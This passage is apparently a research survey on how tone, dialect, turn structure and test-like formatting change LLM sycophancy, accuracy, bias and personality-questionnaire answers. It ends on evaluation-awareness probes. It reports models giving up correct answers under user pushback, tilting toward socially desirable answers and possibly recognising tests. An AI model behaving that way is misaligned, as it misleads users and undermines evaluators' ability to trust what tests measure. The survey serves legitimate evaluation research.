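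If the kind of filler explains why the results differ, agreement should rise after UltraChat but not after the technical text, whichever probes follow. If the task explains it, agreement should rise on the advice scenarios after either filler, but not on the claims. If the scoring rule explains it, the same answers should show an increase under only one of the rules. If agreement rises in every combination, the choice of models explains it, and averaging over 14 of them hid a real effect in Gemini. Repeating the test on GPT 5.1 would show whether its agreement also decreases outside the ten advice scenarios.

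Each kind of filler should come in several versions and several lengths, such as 300, 3,000 and 30,000 tokens. Varying the length would help explain the jump in Qwen 7B. If the effect is already complete at 300 tokens, it comes from having an earlier conversation at all, whereas an effect of length should keep growing as the filler gets longer. The team would also need an accuracy control after each filler, to see whether the model still knows the answers.

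Cost is no obstacle. Prasad spent about $680 on more than 80,000 trials, and almost three quarters of that went to the judge model.

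## Register: politeness, formality and spelling

The personal conversations that made models more agreeable were also more casual than the technical filler they replaced, so register may account for part of the difference. Experiments on register change the style of a request but not its content. Most have measured whether the model's answers are correct, but they can also measure what the model advises, or how readily it defers to the user or refuses.

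### Politeness and accuracy

In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote eight prompts each in English, Chinese and Japanese, ranging from very polite to abusive. Native speakers ranked the prompts by politeness, and the models then answered 5,200 to 5,700 exam questions per language with each prompt. In English, GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% with the most polite prompt and 51.9% with the rudest. Llama 2 70B fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, while GPT-4 changed little, from 75.8% to 76.5%.

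Llama still scored 51.3% with the second-rudest prompt, so almost all of its drop came with the rudest one, which called the model a scumbag. In another task in the same study, Llama often refused to answer prompts this rude, so many of its lost points may be refusals. The base version, which had no chat training, lost only 3.5 points between the most polite prompt and the rudest. GPT-4's best and worst scores, 79.1% and 73.9%, came from neighboring levels of politeness. Each level had only one prompt, so wording is a likelier cause of this gap than politeness.

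Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that ChatGPT-4o answered more accurately when prompts were rude. They put phrases of varying politeness before 50 multiple-choice questions and ran each version ten times. Accuracy was 80.8% with very polite phrases and 84.8% with very rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

The four-point gap amounts to two questions out of 50. The significance tests compared the ten runs, so they show that the gap is repeatable on these questions, but not that it would appear on others. If the gap came from two questions switching from wrong to right, its standard error across questions would be 2.8 points, and a 95% interval would include zero. A follow-up by Dobariya and Kumar (2026), also titled *Mind Your Tone*, repeated the test on the same model and found 82.2% accuracy with very polite phrases and 82.6%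 with very rude ones.

The follow-up also used 570 questions from MMLU and added two extreme tones, one in which the user flatters the model and one in which the user threatens to destroy it. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Flattering | Very polite | No phrase | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
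| ChatGPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Two models did about as well with very rude phrases as with very polite ones, and the other two did worse with the rude ones. The drops of 10 and 11 points after flattery and threats are too large to be chance, but their cause is unclear. The neutral questions had no added phrase, so adding one changed the tone, length and oddity of the text together. A neutral phrase of the same length would have been a useful control. The figures also don't separate wrong answers from refusals, and a model that responded to a death threat by urging calm would presumably have scored zero on that question. Dobariya and Kumar speculate that tone changes how much reasoning a model does.

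In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy on the same 1,446 questions in three tones. Of 54 comparisons on three models, four were significant, and chance alone would produce about three. All four were in philosophy or law. Very rude phrases lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.2 points in three of them, and very polite phrases lowered it by 2.1 points in the other. Across the three humanities subjects combined, Llama 4 Scout still scored 1.9 points lower with very rude phrases than with none (interval 0.7 to 3.1). A small loss in that model is therefore plausible.

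Results on other measures are also mixed. ChatGPT-4o scored 88.6% with flattering prompts and 88.5% with very polite ones in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026). *No Universal Courtesy* (Kumar, 2026) scored 22,500 responses in three languages on qualities such as clarity and depth. Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11%, but not in every language or model. On this evidence, ordinary courtesy or rudeness changes accuracy by a point or two in most recent models, and there is little reason to think rudeness helps.

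### Typos, hesitation and medical advice

Advice can change even when average accuracy doesn't. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered each of 61 synthetic messages from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit in nine ways. Two alterations concerned the patient's gender and seven concerned style. A program added typos, extra whitespace or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalization, and Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages in hesitant or colorful language. Four models answered every version three times. Llama 3 8B then identified whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or get some further medical resource.

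To allow for ordinary inconsistency, the researchers subtracted the rate at which advice changed between repeated answers to the original message. The remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points, were these:

| Change to the message | Any change in advice | Change toward managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
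| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The two largest effects are the hardest to attribute to style because the edits also changed the messages' content. Colorful language made the messages 10% to 15% longer and added distress, such as an opening "Oh god". Hesitant language turned "I've developed a rash" into "I think I've developed a rash", which is weaker evidence of a rash. Changes to whitespace and capital letters affect the content much less, but they still altered the advice in 5% to 6% more cases than repetition did.

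The last column counts only changes toward less care. Overall accuracy, measured against clinicians' own answers, stayed about the same, and Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that advice changes, not that a given alteration reliably pushes it in one direction. Evaluators need to count changed answers as well as compare average rates, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

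In a further test with 1,333 cases, most of them from medical exams, all seven alterations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Swapping the patient's gender lowered it about as much as typing in capitals. Since such different edits had nearly the same effect, the cause may be something they share, such as the procedure for producing the altered cases.

A careful reader might also respond to style, since a panicky message can signal a serious problem. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did in response to changes in the patient's gender and the language style. So at least some of the models' sensitivity is probably not good medical judgment.

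### Style as information about the user

Sociolinguists use the matched guise method, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it for 12 versions of five language models. They showed the models tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and translations into standard American English. The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "ignorant", matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and more often chose the death penalty for them in hypothetical murder cases.

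The prompts never mentioned race. Single features of the dialect, such as "finna" for the immediate future, were enough to produce the associations, and a higher density of features strengthened them. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain the results, and found that neither did so adequately. The models apparently used the style as information about who was writing.

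*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to decisions about housing, with 260 sentences in four varieties of English, including Nigerian Pidgin. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when both dialects appeared in one prompt. Users normally write in one style at a time, so an evaluation of ordinary use should put each variant in a separate conversation.

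In all these experiments, the model judged a stranger from their words instead of answering them. Kearney and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by placing real conversations before their questions, but some of those users may have stated their identity outright. The effects they found were also smaller than the number of affected questions suggests, because with about 8,000 conversations a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The largest average gap in recommended starting salary was just over $400.

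Varying the style of a prompt while stating the same user identity helps show whether the style matters in itself or because of what it suggests about the user. Suppose a model agrees with 30% of false claims written in slang and 22% of the same claims written formally. An experimenter then adds "I'm a 45-year-old accountant" to both versions. If the gap shrinks from 8 points to 1, the slang probably mattered because it made the user seem younger or less educated. If the gap stays at 8, the style either has its own effect or suggests something the added sentence doesn't specify, such as the user's mood.

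The reverse test keeps the formal style and changes the stated identity from an accountant to a teenager. If this also raises agreement by about 8 points, apparent age becomes a plausible explanation for the original gap. Both tests are imperfect because stating an identity draws attention to it, and the model may infer other things about an accountant who writes, unusually, like a teenager.

Evaluators can also ask the model what it infers about the writer, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question can't affect the scored answer. Jain and colleagues found that models became more likely to echo users' political views only when they could accurately infer those views from the context. Gourabathina and colleagues removed gender markers from messages, had each model guess the patient's gender, and found that style changes had different effects for patients guessed to be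 male and those guessed to be female. The two groups may also have differed in their symptoms.

A model's stated guesses about a writer may not reveal everything that influences it. GPT-4 associated African Americans with positive words when asked about them directly, but with negative words when given only text in their dialect. Identical guesses about the writers of two variants are therefore only moderate evidence that identity had no effect.

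### Register and sycophancy

Few experiments have directly tested whether register affects sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists features that earlier studies have linked to sycophancy, including model size, the user's language, the topic and the user's demographic group, but register is not among them. The casual prompts in the dual-stance evaluation also described the user as a friend, so the evaluation did not isolate the effect of style.

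*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) added wrong outside opinions to medical questions, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell when the wording was assertive. Llama 3 8B was less affected by an assertive tone but followed opinions attributed to experts. But assertive wording also conveys how sure the speaker is, which is a legitimate reason to give an opinion more weight.

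Emotional language has a similar problem, because a user's distress is information about the user, whatever style it comes in. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), emotional context led models to hedge more and to soften their disagreement. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) adds angry, joyful, insecure or encouraging text to prompts from a sycophancy test. A judge model then compares the answers to each prompt with and without the emotional text and picks the more positive one. Positivity is a doubtful measure of sycophancy, since a model can correct someone cheerfully.

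The evidence about the model's own warmth is better. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to be warmer raised their error rates by 7.6 points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 when the user stated a wrong belief. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) notes that the effect was larger when users expressed vulnerability. The training changed the models' weights, so the result doesn't show that a warm conversation would have the same effect on an unchanged model.

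None of these studies changes only the formality or slang of a user's false claim, and none separates the register of earlier turns from that of the probe. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) has a design that could be adapted, though it measured how models describe themselves. It crossed several conditions over 200 sessions, including whether the interviewer was warm or restrained and whether the questions came in one continuous conversation or each started a new one.

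For sycophancy, the experimenter would write one unrelated conversation, perhaps about repairing a bicycle, in a formal and a casual version, and follow each with a formal or casual probe. If A(h, p) is the rate of agreement with false claims after a history in register h and a probe in register p, the effect of a casual history on a formal probe is:

A(casual, formal) − A(formal, formal)

Repeating the same subtraction with a casual probe shows whether the effect depends on the probe's style. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message largely determined how close models were to their usual assistant character, so the probe's register might matter more than the history's. A sudden switch of style could also have its own effect, for instance by suggesting that the user has pasted in someone else's text.

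The assistant's earlier turns should be identical in all four combinations. If the model wrote them, they would probably differ. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) found that models adapt their sentence structure to their conversation partner. A second version of the experiment could vary the assistant's register and keep the user's constant. Both versions would need the usual accuracy control and a separate count of refusals.

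### Making and checking the variants

Rewriting hundreds of probes by hand is slow, so experimenters usually have a model do it. The instruction should name the style and list what must stay the same: the facts, the claim, the user's stated confidence and the request. Casual rewrites tend to change the request by adding "right?" to a claim, which asks for agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) studies such tag questions, which are more a matter of a claim's form than of its register. Very formal rewrites can make a probe look like an exam question.

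Models write some styles badly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models underused the dialect's grammar and added stereotyped content. To test dialects, it is safer to start from text that real speakers wrote and translate it into the standard variety, as Hofmann and colleagues did. Random typos are also artificial. The program that Gourabathina and colleagues used turned "few" into "feWw", an error people would rarely type.

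Readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment should then check that the variants in each pair mean the same thing. For each variant, they can write down what the user claims, what the user asks and how sure the user sounds, and the experimenter can discard any pair whose descriptions differ. This would have caught the added "I think" in the message about the rash. For *From a River in Gilead*, two native speakers of Nigerian English checked both the meaning and the authenticity of the model's translations. A second model can screen a large set first, but it may miss the same changes as the model that did the rewriting.

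The variants' style needs checking too. Readers can rank them by formality, as native speakers ranked prompts by politeness for Yin and colleagues. A program can also compare word length and the share of words with Latin roots, two of the measures that *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) applies to models' answers. In that study, models answered about as formally in contexts labeled neutral as in news and school contexts. An experimenter who means to compare neutral wording with casual wording may therefore be comparing formal with casual.

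Matching length is hard because slang and misspellings often break into more tokens than standard words do, so two variants with the same number of words can differ in token count. Padding the shorter one adds new content. Evaluators can instead keep the token difference within a few percent and include a longer and a shorter version in each style to estimate the effect of length separately from that of style.

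Finally, each probe needs at least two independent rewrites in every style. Paraphrasing alone changed some of the medical answers in the study by Yang and colleagues, so the answers to a formal and a casual version will probably differ somewhat even if register has no effect. If the answers to two casual versions differ as often as the answers to a casual and a formal version, the results are evidence of sensitivity to wording but not of a separate effect of register.

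## Conversational format: turns, roles and the form of a claim

Conversational format, unlike register, can change while nearly every word of a message stays the same. A user can send a request in one message or in five, state a wrong belief before or after the model answers, and phrase that belief as a claim or a question. Some of these changes affect the model's behavior much more than filler or politeness does.

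### One message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into short pieces. They split a math problem about making snowballs, for example, into five pieces. The first asked how long it would take before Jay was ready for the snowball fight, and the others gave the setting, his hourly rate, the target and the rate of melting. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, and the model under test replied each time. They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, across six tasks that included writing Python functions, querying databases and summarizing documents.

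The models' scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction was split across several turns instead of given all at once. GPT-4.1's success rate on database queries fell from 93.0% to 46.0%. In a control condition that joined the same pieces into one message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss. Two later studies also use this control. *Found in Conversation* (2026) treats performance on the joined version as the ceiling for performance over several turns, and *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) requires the joined version to keep at least 80% of the original score.

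In a smaller experiment on four of the tasks, the simulated user also repeated information. These are the average scores:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces joined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
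| Each turn repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In the fourth row, the last message contains everything that the joined version does, but the scores are 18 and 14 points lower, so the earlier turns must have done some harm. The scores were lower even though the earlier turns gave the model extra chances, because Laban and colleagues credited each conversation with its best answer.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause this in both models the team tested. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then stuck with it.

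Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% loss in accuracy, although some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.224 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

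Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own earlier replies. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss. The gain was almost the same when they repeated the placeholder to match the original reply's word count, so it did not come from the shorter context.

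That small average combines gains and losses, so it doesn't show that bad replies do little damage. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on a task that involves calling other programs and lowered them by 0.133 on coding, where an early draft is presumably useful. When Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them. Some of those improvements must be luck, because the researchers had selected conversations with poor results and had about six replies to try in each. In a fairer comparison with fresh, unedited runs of 40 Qwen conversations, replacing a reply raised the score by 0.085 on average.

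An evaluator who spreads a sycophancy probe over several messages should therefore divide the accuracy control in the same way.

### Before the question or after the answer

A user can present a wrong answer along with the question, or object once the model has replied. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave models an opposing argument written by another model. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), models were more likely to accept the argument when it came as a user's follow-up than when they judged both answers side by side. Detailed reasoning made models more likely to accept an argument, even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual objections also persuaded models more than formal critiques did, even when the objections gave no reasons, so the strength of the argument can't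 explain the whole effect.

Yao and colleagues measured a similar contrast with a single sentence, "I think the answer is B", where B was a wrong option. They used exam questions that chat-trained models had answered correctly. The models switched to B 12% to 52% of the time when the sentence came before the question, and 61% to 100% of the time when it came as a reply to their answer.

The sentence is the same in both positions, but it is slightly better evidence as a reply than as a guess made beforehand, because the user has seen the model's answer and still disagrees. A reply also puts the sentence last in the context. An experimenter could test the effect of position by putting the sentence after the question and options in a single message. If the switching rate stayed near its original level, the larger effect of a reply would have to come from the exchange itself.

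Models differ in whether they give in more often to objections made after an answer or to opinions and doubts stated with the question. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave in to 84.7% of objections and 57.6% of opinions or doubts stated with the question. Qwen2.5 7B gave in to 38.1% of objections and 50.6% of opinions or doubts stated with the question. The wording also differed between the two conditions, which may explain part of either gap.

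### Statements, questions and speakers

*Ask Don't Tell* (2026), by Magda Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, varied whether the user's message was a question or a statement, how certain the speaker sounded and whether the claim was in the first person. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, statements produced more sycophancy than questions, and both greater certainty and first-person wording increased it. Rephrasing the user's input as a question reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did.

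This is useful advice for users, but it doesn't show that grammar alone matters. Someone who writes "The answer is B" clearly has an opinion, while someone who asks "Is the answer B?" may not, so a model that treats the user's opinion as evidence should respond to them differently. An experimenter could isolate the effect of form by comparing "I think the answer is B" with "I think the answer is B. Is that right?" *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* tests a similar form, the tag question, on 106 models.

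The verb used to report a claim can change how much the claim moves a model. Yao and colleagues found that "I insist the answer is B" generally moved models more than "I think the answer might be B". But a professor who "insisted" generally moved them less than one who "said" the same thing, perhaps because people often sound doubtful when they report that someone else insisted.

Their experiment also included a sentence that mentioned an option without claiming it was correct: "One of the listed options is B." This sentence had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Much of the apparent deference in such tests may therefore be priming by the letter itself. Without this control, an evaluator would attribute the whole effect to the speaker.

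Shapira and colleagues tested whether four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, respond differently to a claim depending on who makes it. They took exam questions that each model could answer correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the user endorsed it than when an unnamed third party did, and much more often still when an expert or reference work did. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than to the user's.

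Users' claims to expertise may matter less. *When Truth Is Overridden*, by Keyu Wang and colleagues, tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, a simple statement of opinion reliably produced sycophancy, while claimed expertise had a negligible effect.

These experiments mostly change which source the user's message cites, not where the claim appears. A sentence about a note on a desk, for example, is still part of the user's message. Shapira and colleagues came closer to testing placement by comparing a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer with a user who reported the same result. The user's report swayed most models nearly as much as the tool's output did, so the apparent quality of the evidence seems to have mattered more than whether it appeared in the tool's output or the user's message.

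Neither Yao's team nor Shapira's put the false claim in the system prompt. A direct test would put the same sentence, attributed to the same named source, in the system prompt, a user message and an attached document in turn. It would also need a control for each location that mentions the answer without asserting it, since models may give more weight to any text in a system prompt.

### What training adds

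Yao and colleagues followed 13 versions of open models, from base models to the released chatbots. The later training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It continues with preference optimization, which trains the model toward answers that raters prefer. To compare models at different stages, the researchers calculated how far a suggestion moved a model and how strongly it had favored its own answer:

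lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer), without the suggestion

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If it gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, its lead is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. It would keep its answer after a push of 1.5 but switch after a push of 2.5. Two models with different leads can therefore respond equally strongly to a user and still switch at very different rates.

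Later training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, although accuracy hardly changed on most of the tests. When the claim came before the question, the chatbots switched less often than their base models, but the claim didn't push them any less. The base models already gave more weight to some speakers than to others. In ten comparisons between sentences, repeated on four sets of questions, the same sentence had more effect on both the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases.

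The result was different when the user objected to an answer by writing, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without offering an alternative. The three base models that the team could test gave up at most 20% of their correct answers, except that Qwen2.5 gave up more of its least firmly held ones. The released chatbots gave up more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. Tülu 3 models gave up answers most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimization reduced this. OLMo 2 models did so more often after each training stage. So preference optimization can't be the only cause, though it may add to the problem in some models.

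The base models' steadiness may be partly due to copying. Their first answer was still in the context, and Ren and Wang found that base models gained much more than chat models from having their earlier answers there. A base model that repeats the letter of its last answer would look independent. The base version of Llama 3.1 was also less steady when the user named an alternative, switching about half the time however large its lead. Yao and colleagues also cite a study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave way to a bare challenge about half the time.

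Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging these changes. If the user's opinion is independent of the model's, it should shift the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the lead. Suppose a user answers four-option questions correctly 70% of the time and spreads their mistakes evenly over the other three options. If they choose B, the push should be ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.9. The single-message results roughly fit this pattern, since the push varied by at most a factor of two or three while the lead grew several-fold.

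Reasonable deference to the user doesn't explain the replies. When the user named an alternative, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave up nearly all of even its most firmly held answers. Its typical lead was about 6, and overturning a lead that large would be justified only if the user were right more than 99% of the time. That lead may be too large, since the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 89% or more but got only 57% to 71% of the questions right. Overconfidence would justify some willingness to reconsider, but not giving up firm and weak answers equally often.

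Shapira and colleagues propose that such errors are a form of in-context updating, the generally useful process of revising answers when given new information. On their account, the model gives the user's unsupported opinion too much weight, but not necessarily to win approval. In one test, they told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer.

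They then looked for weights inside two open models that support sycophancy. They selected 1,000 weights using examples in which the model gave in to a user, and set them to zero. Llama 3.1 8B then gave in to 37.5% of the users' suggestions and doubts, down from 57.4%, while removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. General abilities stayed close to their original level, but the models also became less responsive to good information. The table shows how far different claims moved the log-odds toward the suggested answer:

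| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User, correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source, correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention removed 35% of the effect of a user's wrong claim and 53% of the effect of a reliable source's correction. It was more selective in Qwen, where it removed 42% of the wrong claim's effect and 25% of the correction's. Both models became less responsive to corrections, so a low sycophancy score after such an intervention may partly reflect resistance to correction. Evaluators can detect this by including questions that the model gets wrong and having a credible source supply the right answer.

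The two accounts are compatible. A model could learn to use claims in its context during its original training, and later training could make it too responsive to objections. But the pruning experiment can't show whether the two behaviors depend on the same weights, because half of its examples were single messages and half were objections after an answer. Selecting weights using one format and testing them on the other would be more informative. Pruning also had no consistent effect on flattery or on siding with users in personal conflicts, so this explanation may not apply to the advice scenarios of Jain and colleagues.

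### When format changes the evidence

A contrast is purely one of format if the new arrangement gives a sensible reader no reason to answer differently. Few of these experiments fully meet that standard:

| Contrast | What else changes |
|---|---|
| With or without a chat template | Nothing that bears on the answer |
| Request in one message or several | The model's replies to the incomplete request |
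| Tool result or user's report of it | The chance that the user misreported it |
| Claim before the question or after the answer | The user has seen the answer and still disagrees |
| Statement or question | How strongly the user seems to hold the belief |
| User, stranger or professor | How reliable the source seems |

An experimenter can make the second contrast closer to a pure test of format by using fixed, empty replies, as Li and colleagues did. A comparison between statements and questions has to keep the user's confidence the same in both versions. Changing the speaker always changes the evidence, so it tests how a model weighs sources and can't serve as a control for format.

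Yao and colleagues ran every model with and without a chat template. The template neither created nor removed deference, but it roughly doubled the typical lead of Mistral's chat model, from between 5 and 8 to between 14 and 16. An evaluator who counted only changed answers could therefore find that model less deferential with the template, even if the user's claim shifted it just as much.

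## Prompts that look like tests

Many of the experiments on conversational format used exam questions with lettered options, but people rarely write to a chatbot that way. Tests also often have numbered items, a blank field after the word "Answer" or a long series of similar questions. If these features change how a model behaves, a test may measure behavior that ordinary users seldom encounter. The model might infer that someone is testing it and adapt, much as people respond to demand characteristics, or the features might change its answers without any such inference.

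### Longer questionnaires and more desirable answers

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of one to 20 items, starting a new session for each batch. The items measured openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood) on a scale from 1 to 5. People generally consider it desirable to score high on the first four traits and low on neuroticism.

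As the batches grew from 1 item to 20, GPT-4's answers became more desirable on all five traits. Its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20, for example, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 88th. Going from 1 item to 10 shifted Llama 3 by 0.98 standard deviations and Llama 2 by only 0.18. All these models are now several generations old.

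GPT-4 may have recognized the questionnaire. When shown five random items, it identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, while showing it only one item, shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once.

Some of the shift may come from a growing tendency to agree with whatever the items stated, so Salecha and colleagues reworded the items to check. The average shift was 0.76 points when agreement always meant more of the trait and 0.37 when it always meant less. Agreement should push scores in opposite directions in the two versions, so if the effects of desirability and agreement simply add, desirability contributed about 0.57 points and agreement about 0.2. These estimates are rough because the reworded items contained negations, which may affect answers in other ways.

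A longer battery also gives the model more of its own answers to copy. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) asked models 120 personality items one at a time and left the earlier items and answers in the context. It then replaced every earlier answer with "neither accurate nor inaccurate", an option the models had normally chosen two or three times. After that change, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. Item order also had a large effect on Gemini and Llama, especially when all the items about one trait were grouped together, but very little effect on the two GPT models.

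A model can copy without recognizing that it is being tested. Copying can't easily explain why GPT-4's answers moved in the desirable direction on every trait, though it could amplify a small existing tendency.

### Options, scales and free answers

The order of the answer options can matter as much as the number of items. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reversed the options on a depression questionnaire and converted the answers back to the original scale. GPT-4o mini and Llama then scored as less depressed, enough to change their severity category, while Qwen scored as slightly more depressed. Both versions look equally like a test, so the models recognizing a test doesn't explain these changes.

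*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tests three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on the same questions in several formats. In one story, a girl finds her math class too easy and a boy is scared of failing. When asked who is bad at math, Llama 3.1 8B chose "The girl" from three options but wrote "Neither of them" when it could answer freely. It gave a middling rating to the statement that the boy is bad at math.

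Across 360 such questions, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. In free text, models more often avoided choosing either person, which lowered the bias score. On the rating scales, strong answers in opposite directions often canceled out, so an average near zero could hide a lot of stereotyping. Merzlyakova and colleagues caution that changing the format also changes the task. Choosing between the boy and the girl requires comparing them, while rating a statement about the boy does not.

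Studies of cultural values differ on which way multiple choice shifts the results. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' choices were close to random once option order and labels were corrected for. In another, the effects of cultural alignment grew stronger when models could answer freely.

Changing the question format can also make it harder for models to skew their answers to look good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models play 50 invented characters and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. When the models rated 60 statements separately, telling them to impress made their answers far more desirable. The shift was much smaller when they had to choose which of two equally desirable statements fit better, using the same set of statements. Because the models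 were told to impress, the experiment doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

Users mainly need to know whether a model's questionnaire answers predict how it responds to ordinary requests. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured the probability that eight open models assigned to prewritten replies to real requests. Earlier research with human raters had linked each reply to particular values or traits. Two questionnaires about values ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the weak correlation in models isn't simply due to the questionnaires and replies being unrelated. However, a model writing its own replies might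 show a different profile.

### Evidence from inside the models

Other researchers look for evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to recognize a test, in its activations. They often use a linear probe. Despite its name, this is not a question put to the model, like the probes in behavioral experiments, but a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations. They run the model on test prompts and ordinary prompts, record a list of activations, a, for each one, and find weights w and a constant b that best separate the two groups:

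P(test) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

The term w·a multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If the classifier works on new prompts, the activations must differ between the two groups. That doesn't show which difference between the prompts is responsible, or whether the difference affects the model's answers.

Benchmark questions and users' messages differ in layout as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the two with a 2×2 design, using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The tests in benchmark format were questions from MMLU and two similar collections. The casually worded requests were opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, matched to the benchmark questions in length. For the requests in benchmark format, a model rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark items, such as questions with four lettered options.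 Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues, stood in for casually worded tests.

Devbunova trained one classifier in the standard way, on benchmark tests and ordinary requests only, and another on all four groups. This is the percentage of prompts that each classifier labeled as tests:

| Prompts | Standard training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | 98.8 | 98.5 |
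| Casually worded tests | 0.0 | 100.0 |
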